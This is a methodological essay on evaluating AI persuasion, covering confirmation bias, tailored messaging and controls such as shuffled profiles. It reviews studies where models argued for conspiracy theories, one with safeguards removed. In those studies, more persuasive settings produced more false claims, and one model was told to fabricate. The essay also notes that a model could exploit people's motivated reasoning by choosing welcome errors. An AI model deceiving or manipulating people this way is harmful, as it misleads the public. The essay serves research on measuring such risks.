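Even a randomised experiment with separate controls can't show that unequal effects come from bias. Suppose two residents, Priya and Tom, both give a 50 per cent chance that the levy would cut bus waits by at least five minutes. Each reads the same AI-written message, which reports that a trial in another town succeeded. Both think that an honest source would report a success with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, while a source that was only selling the levy would report a success either way. If h is the probability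 that the source is honest, then:

likelihood ratio = (0.8h + 1 − h) ÷ (0.2h + 1 − h)

Priya puts h at 90 per cent, so her likelihood ratio is 2.9 and she moves to 75 per cent. Tom puts it at 20 per cent, so his ratio is 1.1 and he moves to 53 per cent. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but if Priya supports the levy and Tom opposes it, their responses look just like confirmation bias.

A low opinion of unwelcome evidence can be rational too. Suppose two other residents both start with h at 50 per cent, but one gives the claim about bus waits a 90 per cent chance of being true and the other gives it 10 per cent. After reading that the trial succeeded, the believer should put h at 43 per cent and the doubter at 21. Given the doubter's beliefs, an honest source would probably not have reported a success, so the doubter has more reason to suspect the source. The ratings in the 1979 study could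 have arisen in the same way.

Guess and Coppock note that backlash can be consistent with Bayes' rule if people disagree about what a message implies. If Tom believed that campaigners boast about waiting times mainly when a plan won't reduce them, he might think the message had a 40 per cent chance of appearing if the claim were true and a 60 per cent chance if it were false. His confidence in the claim should then fall from 50 to 40 per cent.

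Before residents read anything, the developer could ask how much they trust the model, then compare supporters and opponents who trust it equally. This helps only partly, because people might distrust a model for having disagreed with them in the past, in which case the trust rating would also reflect the bias.

Another approach is to give people verdicts of known accuracy and compare their responses to good and bad news. Thaler lists three studies in which people responded more to good news and five in which they did not. People in such experiments tend to underuse all the evidence, so a modest difference between their responses to good and bad news is hard to detect. Thaler cites Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) among the researchers who argue that unmotivated errors, such as caution or lazy thinking, matter far more than people's wishes.

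### Messages that carry no information

Thaler's own design avoids the problem, because a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from its messages. A source that always tells the truth or one that always lies says whether the right answer is above or below a person's median guess, and the person estimates the chance that the source was the truthful one. In log-odds:

log-odds of a truthful source = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × pull of the motive

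People expect each message equally often from both sources, so the log likelihood ratio is zero and any difference in trust between the two messages must come from the last term. That term represents motivated reasoning, which distorts inferences towards conclusions a person finds attractive, and φ measures how susceptible the person is to it.

Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with about 1,000 Americans. One question asked for the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, which Republicans would presumably prefer to be high and Democrats to be low. Across nine politicised topics, people thought messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages against it. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States,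 fell between the two. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

People also trusted the lying source about 6 points more than the truthful one on the politicised topics. Their wrong guesses tended to lean towards what they wanted to believe, so the lying source pointed them further in the direction they already favoured. A model given someone's politics and their guess could exploit this by choosing errors they would welcome.

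To adapt the design, the developer picks questions with known numerical answers, such as the average yearly charge in towns that already have a levy like this one. Suppose a resident guesses £50. The computer secretly selects a truthful or a lying version of the model, which determines whether the message will say the charge is above or below £50. Opponents of the levy would presumably prefer to hear "above" and supporters "below".

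Half the residents see the statement alone, and the rest see it inside a message written by the model. If residents trust welcome statements more than unwelcome ones by 9 points when the statements stand alone and by 15 points when they appear in the model's messages, the model's wording has added 6 points of motivated reasoning.

The wording must not give evidence about the charge, and the truthful and lying versions must use the same text for the same statement. Otherwise a careful reader could learn something from the text, and the likelihood ratio would no longer be 1. This rules out the factual arguments that AI persuaders rely on most, so the experiment can only test the effect of tone and framing.

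Residents also have to report the right kind of guess. If opponents of the levy systematically guessed too low, they would have good reason to trust the statement "above". Thaler asked for a range as well as a guess, and found similar results among answers where the guess was exactly in the middle of the range. The developer should also ask for a range and include some neutral questions. The choice of questions also matters, because *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) found more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones.

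Finding no gap would not rule out every form of confirmation bias. The design cannot detect people who cling to their original belief about the source, because they will give the same answer after "above" as after "below". Measuring this requires estimating the weight people give their priors, which is α in Grether's regression.

### Two experiments with AI

Recchia and colleagues also tested a possible remedy for confirmation bias. Participants talked with the model about questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers.

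People who saw both arguments moved towards the model's own answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the rest. Those shifts would take someone who started at 50 per cent to 74 and 83 per cent respectively. Seeing both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. People's final answers were right 73 per cent of the time with both arguments and 69 per cent without, compared with 75 per cent for the model alone. People who saw both arguments gave probabilities slightly further from the truth, with an average Brier score (a measure of squared error) of 0.376 against 0.329.

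Smaller movement therefore doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Reading both arguments seems to have made people more cautious about the model in general, and the experiment found no significant evidence that this caution was greater when the model was wrong. The participants also had little reason to be biased towards their first answers, which were right only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A levy opponent, by contrast, has a position to defend and might use the argument against the levy to dismiss the one for it.

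In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief started at about 55 on a 0 to 100 scale. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The rise and fall did not differ significantly in size. Standard GPT-4o gave similar results, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

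Choosing people who were unsure makes this a fair comparison of the two directions, because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. However, the results cannot show how believers or sceptics would respond to arguments against a settled belief.

The study had no control group that talked about an unrelated subject. The gap of about 26 points between the two directions is a sound randomised result, but dividing it into a rise and a fall assumes that belief would not have changed otherwise. If belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the true effects were a rise of 15.6 points and a fall of 10.1. For that assumption, the researchers relied on earlier experiments in which people who chatted about an unrelated subject hardly changed their beliefs.

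People's ratings of the arguments again did not match the arguments' effect on their beliefs. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and the model making them as more collaborative, but their beliefs moved no further on average. Very large shifts were more common against the theory: 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points against it, while 7 per cent moved that far towards it. The higher ratings need not reflect bias, because the two sets of arguments differed. More than a quarter of the checked claims for the theories were false, and invented facts can be more striking than real ones.

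The other experiments show that a difference between the two directions can come from the model rather than from its readers. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it. GPT-5.2 did this so often that belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear the case for the theory. An evaluator who never read the transcripts might have concluded that people were resisting misinformation. The developer should check that the model argued for the side it was given before attributing unequal effects to confirmation bias.

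As the example of Priya and Tom would predict, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, though this is only a correlation. Political identification and conservatism were not reliably associated with how far people's views moved. But the participants had picked topics they were unsure about, so partisanship may matter more on an issue like the levy.

The result also depended on which outcome was measured. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had people write a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by at most 9 points, depending on the model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe. A test that measured only posting would have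 found a strong asymmetry that was mostly absent from people's beliefs.

### Letting people choose what to read

Apart from Taber and Lodge's board, these experiments made people read or hear arguments they might have avoided outside the study. Forced exposure is the right way to study how people weigh evidence, but it removes selective exposure, the tendency to choose agreeable material. Suppose the levy message moves supporters and opponents by 5 points each when they have to read it. If 60 per cent of supporters and 20 per cent of opponents would choose to open it, and those who open it respond like everyone else, the average effect falls to 3 points across all supporters and 1 point across all opponents.

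However, people who choose to open a message may respond differently from everyone else. To check this, the developer can ask all residents, before assigning them to a group, whether they would rather read a message for the levy, a message against it or an article about the local football club. The computer then shows a random half the text they chose and the other half one of the three texts at random.

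Among the half of residents who got a random text, the developer compares those who read the levy message with those who read about football, separately for residents who wanted the levy message and residents who did not. For example, the message might move the fifth of opponents who wanted it by 9 points and the other four-fifths by 4. Showing it to all opponents would still move them by 5 points on average, but letting them choose would move them by 1.8 points on average (a fifth of 9) instead of 1 (a fifth of 5). This assumes that opponents who decline the message read nothing else that changes their support.

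The football article matters because real audiences can ignore both sides. Guess and Coppock cite research in which many people, given the choice, picked entertainment over news of any kind. They also cite research in which partisan Facebook users still read a good deal from the other side. Taber and Lodge's students had to open eight political arguments, so the board could measure which side they preferred but not whether they would have chosen to read about politics.

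The analysis has to include everyone in the free-choice half, whether or not they opened a levy message. Comparing those who did with those who didn't would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed.

A test can also let people choose whether to keep seeing the model's messages after they have read some. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*. In each round, people rated a political statement, read three responses to it and could change their rating. For some participants, one response came from a bot that gave accurate information tailored to their likely news sources and style of argument. Everyone then chose three out of six accounts to follow. Ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale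 with the bot and 0.10 without it.

Among those who met the bot, 70 per cent followed it at least once, compared with the 87.5 per cent expected if people had picked three of the six accounts at random in each round. About 38 per cent followed it in all three rounds and 30 per cent never did, whereas random picking would put 12.5 per cent in each group. The bot seems to have attracted some people and put off others.

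To test whether disagreement put people off, an evaluator would randomly assign the bot to agree or disagree with each person's first rating, then compare how many people in each group follow the bot afterwards. For the levy, the bot could argue for or against the charge using equally accurate facts.

During a conversation, a resident can ask the chatbot for reasons to oppose the levy, change the subject or leave. The developer can let residents talk for as long as they like and randomize whether the chatbot opens with a point for or against the levy. The transcripts show whether residents ask for more when the opening point matches their view, and whether they leave sooner when it doesn't.

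## Isolating the effect of tailoring

Suppose a larger levy experiment finds that tailored messages raise support by 4 points compared with an unrelated text. Those 4 points include whatever effect any competent argument for more buses would have had. To isolate the effect of matching the message to the resident, the experiment needs a comparison group that also receives a persuasive message.

The size of the tailoring effect determines which precautions would work. Keeping personal data away from the model would make it much less persuasive if most of the 4 points came from tailoring, but would barely help if most came from ordinary argument.

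### What to compare a tailored message with

A generic message from the same model is the simplest comparison. Both messages should have the same instruction, length and number of drafts, so that only the information about the reader differs. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* did this for its AI-written donation appeals. GPT-4.5 received the same instruction for every post, including a 280-character limit, except that the instruction for generic posts left out the description of the audience.

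Residents in every group should also answer the same questions beforehand, because describing a complaint about the levy could change someone's opinion of it. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) did not keep this step the same across groups in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, which showed American parents two possible climates in 2050. Some parents read a letter from a stranger in the future, and others read one from their own future child. Only the second group entered the child's name and chose an avatar, so picturing the child, rather than reading the letter, could have caused a difference between the groups.

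A profile also gives the model concrete material. If asked to write to a retired resident without a car, the model might describe a trip to a hospital appointment, whereas without a profile it might promise "better services". The hospital example could be more persuasive to everyone, including people who drive.

The shuffled-profile control removes this difference. The model writes a message for every resident, and the computer gives half the residents their own message and the other half a randomly chosen message written for someone else. On average, the messages both groups read are equally concrete and well written, so any difference in support, apart from chance, comes from the match between message and reader.

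How much shuffling can reveal depends on how varied the residents are. Suppose the messages fit only one trait, a match is worth 2 points more than a mismatch, and half the town drives while the other half takes the bus. Half the shuffled messages will match their readers by luck, so shuffling costs 1 point instead of 2. In a town where 90 per cent of people drive, 82 per cent of shuffled messages will match, and shuffling costs only 0.36 points. In general:

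tailored − shuffled = value of a match × (1 − probability of a chance match)

Using opposite profiles as the comparison avoids chance matches, but it can make correct tailoring look more useful than it is, because a message written for someone's opposite can put them off. In the donation study, for example, an older, right-leaning, religious man received "falsely personalised" posts aimed at a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman. In the second of the study's two experiments, people rated the persuasiveness of AI-written posts at 4.93 out of 7 with the correct profile, 4.94 with no profile and 4.55 with the opposite one. An evaluator who had tested only correct and opposite profiles would have reported a 0.38-point advantage for tailoring, even though all of it came from the opposite profile making posts less persuasive.

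Shuffling suits one-off messages better than conversations. If a chatbot is given a bus user's profile but the resident drives, the resident's replies will soon show the mismatch, and the chatbot may either correct itself or keep using the wrong profile. For conversations, it is usually cleaner to compare a chatbot that has the person's profile with one that has none.

A third comparison is with the best single message for everyone, because a campaign without personal data would test several generic messages and send the winner. Suppose the model writes 20 generic levy messages whose true effects average 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A perfect test would pick a message with a true effect of about 4.1 points. If half the variation in the test results is chance, the winner's true effect will average about 3.8 points, but its measured effect will average about 4.6, because chance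 usually raises the top message's score. The developer should therefore choose the message with one sample of residents and measure its effect with another.

Tappin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison for political microtargeting, which means aiming different messages at different groups or individuals. They tested advertisements in advance and used machine learning to decide who should see which one. On a single issue, this was about 70 per cent more persuasive than alternatives such as showing everyone the advertisement that had tested best. Targeting by party affiliation alone produced this gain, and adding other characteristics did not increase it. Wittenberg, one of the researchers, stresses in MIT News' *Study* (2023) the importance of knowing when microtargeting works as well as whether it does.

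### Splitting a result into its parts

Suppose the larger levy experiment has four groups. Relative to the unrelated text, support rises by 4.0 points with tailored messages, 3.6 with shuffled ones and 3.0 with generic ones.

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic − unrelated text | 3.0 | An ordinary argument for the levy | 75% |
| Shuffled − generic | 0.6 | Writing from a profile, whoever reads the result | 15% |
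| Tailored − shuffled | 0.4 | Fit between message and reader | 10% |
| Tailored − unrelated text | 4.0 | All persuasion by the tailored message | 100% |

The tailoring effect is 0.4 points. A developer with only the tailored and unrelated texts might report 4.0, which is ten times too high. Adding the generic group would bring the estimate down to 1.0, but that would still include the benefit of more concrete writing.

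The 0.6 points may combine a gain of 0.9 from concrete writing with a loss of 0.3 from mismatched details. In that case, an equally concrete message that made no assumptions about its reader would achieve 3.9 points, and correct tailoring would beat it by only 0.1. The developer could check this with a fifth group that reads messages about a named third person, such as a retired woman who takes the bus to hospital. Those messages would be as concrete as the tailored ones without getting anything wrong about the reader.

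To decide whether to use personal data, a campaign can compare tailored messages with the best single message. If tailored messages achieve 4.0 points and the best single message achieves 3.8, using the data gains the campaign 0.2 points, but if the single message achieves 4.2, the campaign would do better to ignore the data.

Even with 2,000 residents in each group and a first rating from everyone, each difference has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, too wide to tell whether fit contributed anything.

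### Ratings, attitudes and money

The most favourable evidence for tailoring comes largely from studies that asked people to judge the messages. Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements and appeals for people with particular personalities, moral values or political views. In one experiment, 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew read a tailored and a generic advertisement for a weekend in Rome. Counting only the first advertisement each person saw, people rated the tailored version 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. A similar test with sneaker advertisements found no significant difference.

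In another of these experiments, 320 people each saw only one version of a phone advertisement and one version of a speech about climate action. Matching the text to the reader raised the ratings of both texts, but had no significant effect on how much people said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. Ratings are a poor guide to which message will change more minds, and the amounts were hypothetical.

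In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) found small but consistent advantages in four studies of political advertisements matched to personality. They then simulated 100,000 responses and found that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match moved an extra 2,490 people past the midpoint of a five-point scale of perceived persuasiveness. They describe these people as persuaded, but the simulation predicts how people would rate an advertisement, not how they would vote. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) later tested pop-up warnings about personality-tailored advertisements in three studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. The targeted versions were still more persuasive when people saw the warnings.

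Experiments that measure opinions on policy have found much smaller effects from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built a web application that put people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's instructions and produced a new message for each person. Their experiment had 8,587 participants and covered four political issues. The messages were persuasive, but the targeted ones were no more persuasive than the untargeted ones. Varying the number and type of personal details did not change this result.

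*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with GPT-4 in experiments on immigration (1,862 people) and school teaching (1,819 people). Every participant in a persuasion group received arguments against their own position. A generic message, a tailored message and a short argumentative conversation each moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they are evidence against a large benefit from this kind of tailoring, but they don't rule out a small one.

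Studies using real money have had mixed results. In the donation study, participants could split a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities, each with its own post. Either a person or GPT-4.5 wrote each post, which was generic, tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or falsely tailored to those traits. In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts raised an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts and 11.0 per cent for falsely tailored ones.

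The researchers reused the same AI posts in both experiments, so better AI tailoring can't explain the change in results. They replaced the human writers with new ones, who wrote tailored appeals for people like themselves. The effect of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the change could be due to the new human posts, the new participants or chance. The design also made the charities compete for the same ten cents, so the second result shows that a tailored appeal can win a larger share when it appears beside generic ones. A charity that sends each person a single appeal might not see the same gain.

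Powdthavee and colleagues also let parents donate a real 50-cent bonus and measured their support for a package of climate policies. Neither kind of letter had a detectable effect on either outcome compared with a factual report, and a letter from the parent's own future child did no better than one from a stranger. But of the 2,422 parents who passed the other checks, the main analysis kept only the 1,654 who had opened both climate scenarios, with 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the groups started at equal size, about 82 per cent of the report group remained, but only 64 per cent of the stranger group and 59 per cent of the child group. The parents who remained in the letter groups may have differed from those who remained in the report group, so comparing the two letters is more reliable than comparing either with the report.

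### Different comparison groups

The best-known figure in favour of tailored conversations combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating an AI instead of a human. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people took part in short debates against another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81.7 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than participants who debated a human without it.

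That comparison changes both the persuader and the information available to it. Even without the information, GPT-4 had 21.3 per cent higher odds of success than the humans, though the difference was not statistically significant. Dividing the first result by the second (1.817 ÷ 1.213) gives about 1.5, so having the information raised GPT-4's odds of success by about 50 per cent rather than 82.

The 50 per cent estimate is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent interval for the ratio from about 1, which would mean no effect, to a little over 2. Tailored GPT-4 beat humans significantly and untailored GPT-4 did not, but this doesn't show that tailoring worked, because two results can fall just either side of the significance threshold without differing reliably from each other.

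The personality studies often compare matched messages with mismatched ones, so the gap includes any harm from the mismatch. Simchon and colleagues compare a perfect match with a typical mismatch. Comparing the best match with the worst instead raised their simulated total from 2,490 people to 11,405. A campaign without personal data would not send everyone the worst possible message, so the larger figure overstates what it would gain by buying the data.

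### Different kinds of tailoring

Models can tailor how they present an argument or which argument they make. To see which their model had done, Argyle and colleagues used software to map its messages by meaning. The tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, so the model had used the personal information. But when the researchers mapped one-sentence summaries of the main arguments, the clusters overlapped heavily. Their experiments therefore mostly tested whether presenting much the same argument differently makes it more persuasive. Tappin and colleagues chose between existing advertisements, which could make different arguments. This may be one reason they found a larger gain from tailoring.

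Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest case for a policy may persuade most people, whatever their age or party, and that GPT-4 may misjudge what narrow demographic groups believe. For the levy, a model might assume that a 25-year-old cares about the climate when she is worried about rent. If a good argument works on nearly everyone, better profiles will not help much, but if the model is guessing badly, asking the 25-year-old what she thinks should help a great deal.

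Tailoring a message to beliefs a person has stated avoids having to guess what they believe. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. An AI model responded to the claim each person had described, using either information chosen for that person or arguments that fitted their values. Both kinds of conversation reduced confidence in the claim compared with a neutral conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was false. Their effects did not differ significantly from each other.

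The experiments suggest that appealing to values has no clear advantage over giving information. They aren't evidence that tailoring makes no difference, because both conversations addressed the person's own claim and so were tailored to the most relevant fact about that person. Testing whether it helps to answer someone's own claim would require a group in which the AI argued equally hard against a different, commonly held claim about the election.

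The same test would be useful for the levy. The developer could have the model answer each resident's main objection, another resident's objection, or the most common objection in town. If 60 per cent of residents object to the cost, a message about cost will suit most people without using anyone's data. Tailoring to objections can therefore increase persuasion most where people object for many different reasons.

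### Tailoring compared with other ways to persuade

The largest experiment on the subject measured tailoring alongside several other influences on persuasion. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The team tried three methods of tailoring:

- They gave the model the person's first rating of the issue and a written explanation of it.
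- They trained models on past conversations together with those answers and nine further details, such as age and party.
- They used the same information to train a reward model, a second model that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any study. The average gain is reliably above zero but was too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect, so the two sets of results are compatible.

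The average condition moved people by 9.4 points, and several other changes made more difference than tailoring. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be persuasive. Training the underlying model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points. A reward model without personal data added 2.32 points for open-source models and 0.63 for commercial models.

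The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training, instruction and tailoring would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its factual claims inaccurate.

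These were conversations, so the model was already responding to what each person said, and the 0.43 points measure only the added effect of prior information. To measure the effect of responding, an evaluator could compare a normal chatbot with one that delivers the same arguments in a fixed order, whatever the person replies.

### When every AI message is tailored

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, published in October 2026, had no group that read generic AI texts, so it could not show whether tailoring works. Its 835 participants read either neutral texts or tailored ones on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. The tailored texts came from GPT-4 or from one of three differently trained versions of a small Llama model. All four models received each person's demographic details, political orientation and description of an important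 personal value.

The paper treated the benefit of tailoring as settled, citing a figure of 81.2 per cent from the later published version of the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues. That figure, like the one in the working paper, compares GPT-4 with humans and does not isolate the effect of the profile.

Attitudes shifted by an average of 0.055 scale points after GPT-4's tailored texts and 0.056 after the neutral ones. The paper reports that it could not reproduce the gain of over 80 per cent from personalisation, but the experiment did not test that gain because it had no generic GPT-4 texts for comparison. The result fits three possibilities. If generic texts would also have had no effect, tailoring added nothing. If they would have moved people by 0.05 points more than the neutral texts, tailoring made the texts less persuasive. If they would have moved people the wrong way, tailoring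 helped.

The success of the trained Llama models is not evidence that tailoring works. The version trained on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments shifted attitudes by 0.178 points, well above the neutral texts, while the version trained only on conspiracy websites shifted them by 0.103. Both versions tailored their texts in the same way, so the gap between them is good evidence that the persuasion training worked, but it doesn't show how either would have done without the profiles.

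The missing comparison would have been easy to add. The developer can randomly assign each resident both a model and a type of message, tailored or generic. With two models, this gives four AI groups, enough to compare the models, measure the benefit of tailoring for each, and see whether one makes better use of a profile.

### Tactics that models happened to use

Some researchers look for the causes of persuasion in conversation transcripts. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 political conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten tactics. Two of the tactics were forms of tailoring, namely asking about the user's situation and responding directly to the user's earlier claims. The researchers checked which tactics correlated with larger changes in attitude, measured on a five-point scale.

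Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone their state representative, had the strongest positive association with attitude change. Each extra point on that rating was associated with 0.38 points more attitude change. Each extra point for challenging the person's position was associated with 0.33 points less, and citing sources and numbers had almost no association.

Banning calls to action would not necessarily make a model less persuasive. A chatbot may wait until a person has come round before suggesting that they phone a representative, and otherwise keep arguing. Suppose 50 levy residents are receptive and will move by 10 points whatever the chatbot does, while 50 others will not move at all. The chatbot ends with a call to action for 40 of the receptive residents and 10 of the others. Residents who get one move by 8 points on average and the rest by 2, so the call to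 action appears to add 6 points even though it has no effect.

Chen and colleagues warn that their results are associations and that the choice of tactic may depend on how receptive the person is. The associations hardly changed when the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and instruction, so differences between models or instructions are unlikely to explain them. But the problem in the levy example would remain, because it comes from differences between people. This problem also affects the ratings for tailoring, because a chatbot can respond more closely to someone who writes long, thoughtful messages, and such people may be easier or harder to persuade for other reasons.

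Randomly assigning instructions gives better evidence. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their models one of eight strategies, and the instruction to use information was the most persuasive. It also produced the most factual claims. Across the strategies, the number of claims had a correlation of 0.76 with persuasion, with a very wide interval of 0.05 to 0.99. But they randomized the instruction, not the number of claims, and the instruction may also have changed the tone and structure of the conversation. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the same kind of instruction to newer models and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

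Researchers can test whether an association is causal by changing the suspected cause, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments. The more persuasive models also made more false claims, so the false claims might have been what persuaded people. To test this, they told one group's model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary information instruction, but its persuasiveness did not increase significantly. The change in accuracy was small, so this is only weak evidence that false claims do not make messages more persuasive.

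The developer can test tailoring within a conversation in the same way, by randomly choosing, for each resident, whether the chatbot may refer to what they have said about themselves. The developer should read a sample of transcripts to check that the chatbot followed this instruction, but should compare all residents in the two groups, including those with whom the chatbot did not follow it.

### What richer user histories might change

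Most of these experiments gave the model a few demographic facts, a personality score or a paragraph of opinion. An assistant that someone has used for a year may have information about their debts, their illnesses and the arguments that changed their mind before. Hackenburg and Margetts, in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), expect other experiments to find advantages for AI tailoring and say their own result might be a lower limit on what models can do. Argyle and colleagues likewise accept that some hard-to-obtain background information might matter more than the details they used.

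Giving a chatbot more information about people does not always make them more receptive to its advice. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated both the chatbot with survey information and the chatbot with summaries of earlier conversations as much more personalised than one with no information. But after the first session, they were less inclined to take advice from either personalised chatbot than from the one with no information, by 0.39 points for the survey version and 0.34 for the version with conversation summaries.

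The drop with the memory version could not have come from personal data, because in the first session there were no previous conversations to summarise. That chatbot differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions about how to personalise. The instructions alone seem to have changed its style in a way people disliked at first. Comparing a chatbot that had both the instructions and data with one that had neither would have made the data look responsible. A cleaner control would give every chatbot the same instructions and vary only whose information it received, as the shuffled-profile control does.

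The survey version's disadvantage shrank by about half over the five days. The rate at which people disclosed personal information also grew faster with the chatbot that had memory than with the ordinary one. If that continued for months, the chatbot would have more information to use in each session, and a single-session test would miss any benefit that built up. However, the study measured willingness to take relationship advice from a chatbot that was not trying to change anyone's opinion, so it can't show whether a chatbot that was trying to persuade people would benefit from the extra information.

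A developer could test this by recruiting users of its assistant who agree to share their chat histories. The model would write each person a message about the levy using their full history, a short demographic profile or no personal information. If messages based on the full history are no more persuasive than those based on the short profile, a lack of detail about the person is probably not what limits tailoring, at least for this issue and model.

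A shuffled group is harder to arrange with real histories, because a message based on one person's medical worries should not reach a stranger. The developer could instead shuffle invented histories of similar length and detail, or let the model use a real history only to choose among arguments that contain no personal facts. With the second method, everyone reads from the same set of texts, and one resident can safely read the argument the model chose for another.

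## Replacing participants with simulated people, automated judges or expert forecasts

Detecting a tailoring effect as small as those in most earlier experiments can take tens of thousands of participants. A developer that produces a new model version every few weeks can't run an experiment that large on each one, so evaluators look for quicker substitutes.

| Substitute | What it produces | What it would have to predict |
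|---|---|---|
| Simulated participants | A model's guesses at the ratings people would give with and without the message | The difference between the average ratings of two randomly assigned human groups |
| Automated judge | A persuasiveness score for each message | Which messages have larger effects on people, and how much larger |
| Attempt-to-persuade test | How often a model tries to persuade when asked | Whether the released model would try, whatever the effect on people |
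| Practitioner forecast | A campaign professional's guess at a message's effect | The same as an automated judge |

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) warns that people often treat results from different automated tests as measures of a single capability.

### Simulated participants and average effects

To simulate the levy experiment, the developer gives a language model a description of a resident, shows it either the levy message or the unrelated text, and asks what rating that resident would give. The developer repeats this for thousands of descriptions and compares the ratings from the two simulated groups.

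*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments, which had 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. The simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the simulations were at least as accurate as human forecasters. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*), so the model had not simply memorised the results.

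However, GPT-4's estimates were around twice as large as the real effects, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026. A correlation cannot reveal this error. If two levy messages have true effects of 5 and 4 points and a simulation predicts 10 and 8, it ranks them correctly but doubles both effects.

Predictions that correlate well with results across very different experiments may also fail to distinguish between similar messages. For example, if the effects in an archive have a standard deviation of 5 points and each prediction is the true effect plus random error, a correlation of 0.85 implies errors with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. The true effects of the 20 generic levy messages had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so with errors of the same size, the correlation between their predicted and true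 effects would be about 0.19.

Simulations are even weaker at predicting who responds to what. Anthis and colleagues report that GPT-4's predictions correlated only weakly with differences in effects between demographic groups and with the results of field experiments. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

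Tailoring works through an interaction between message and reader. Suppose a message about hospital trips moves retired residents by 5 points and commuters by 3, and a message about commuting does the reverse. With equal numbers in each group, both messages average 4 points, while sending each group the message that suits it averages 5. A simulation that got both averages right but missed the interaction would predict 4 points for everyone, and tailoring would appear to add nothing.

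Later tests have mostly confirmed that models can predict the direction of an effect. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated people reproduced the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments, and concluded that simulations can help researchers choose which treatments to test on people. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics. The models did worse on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

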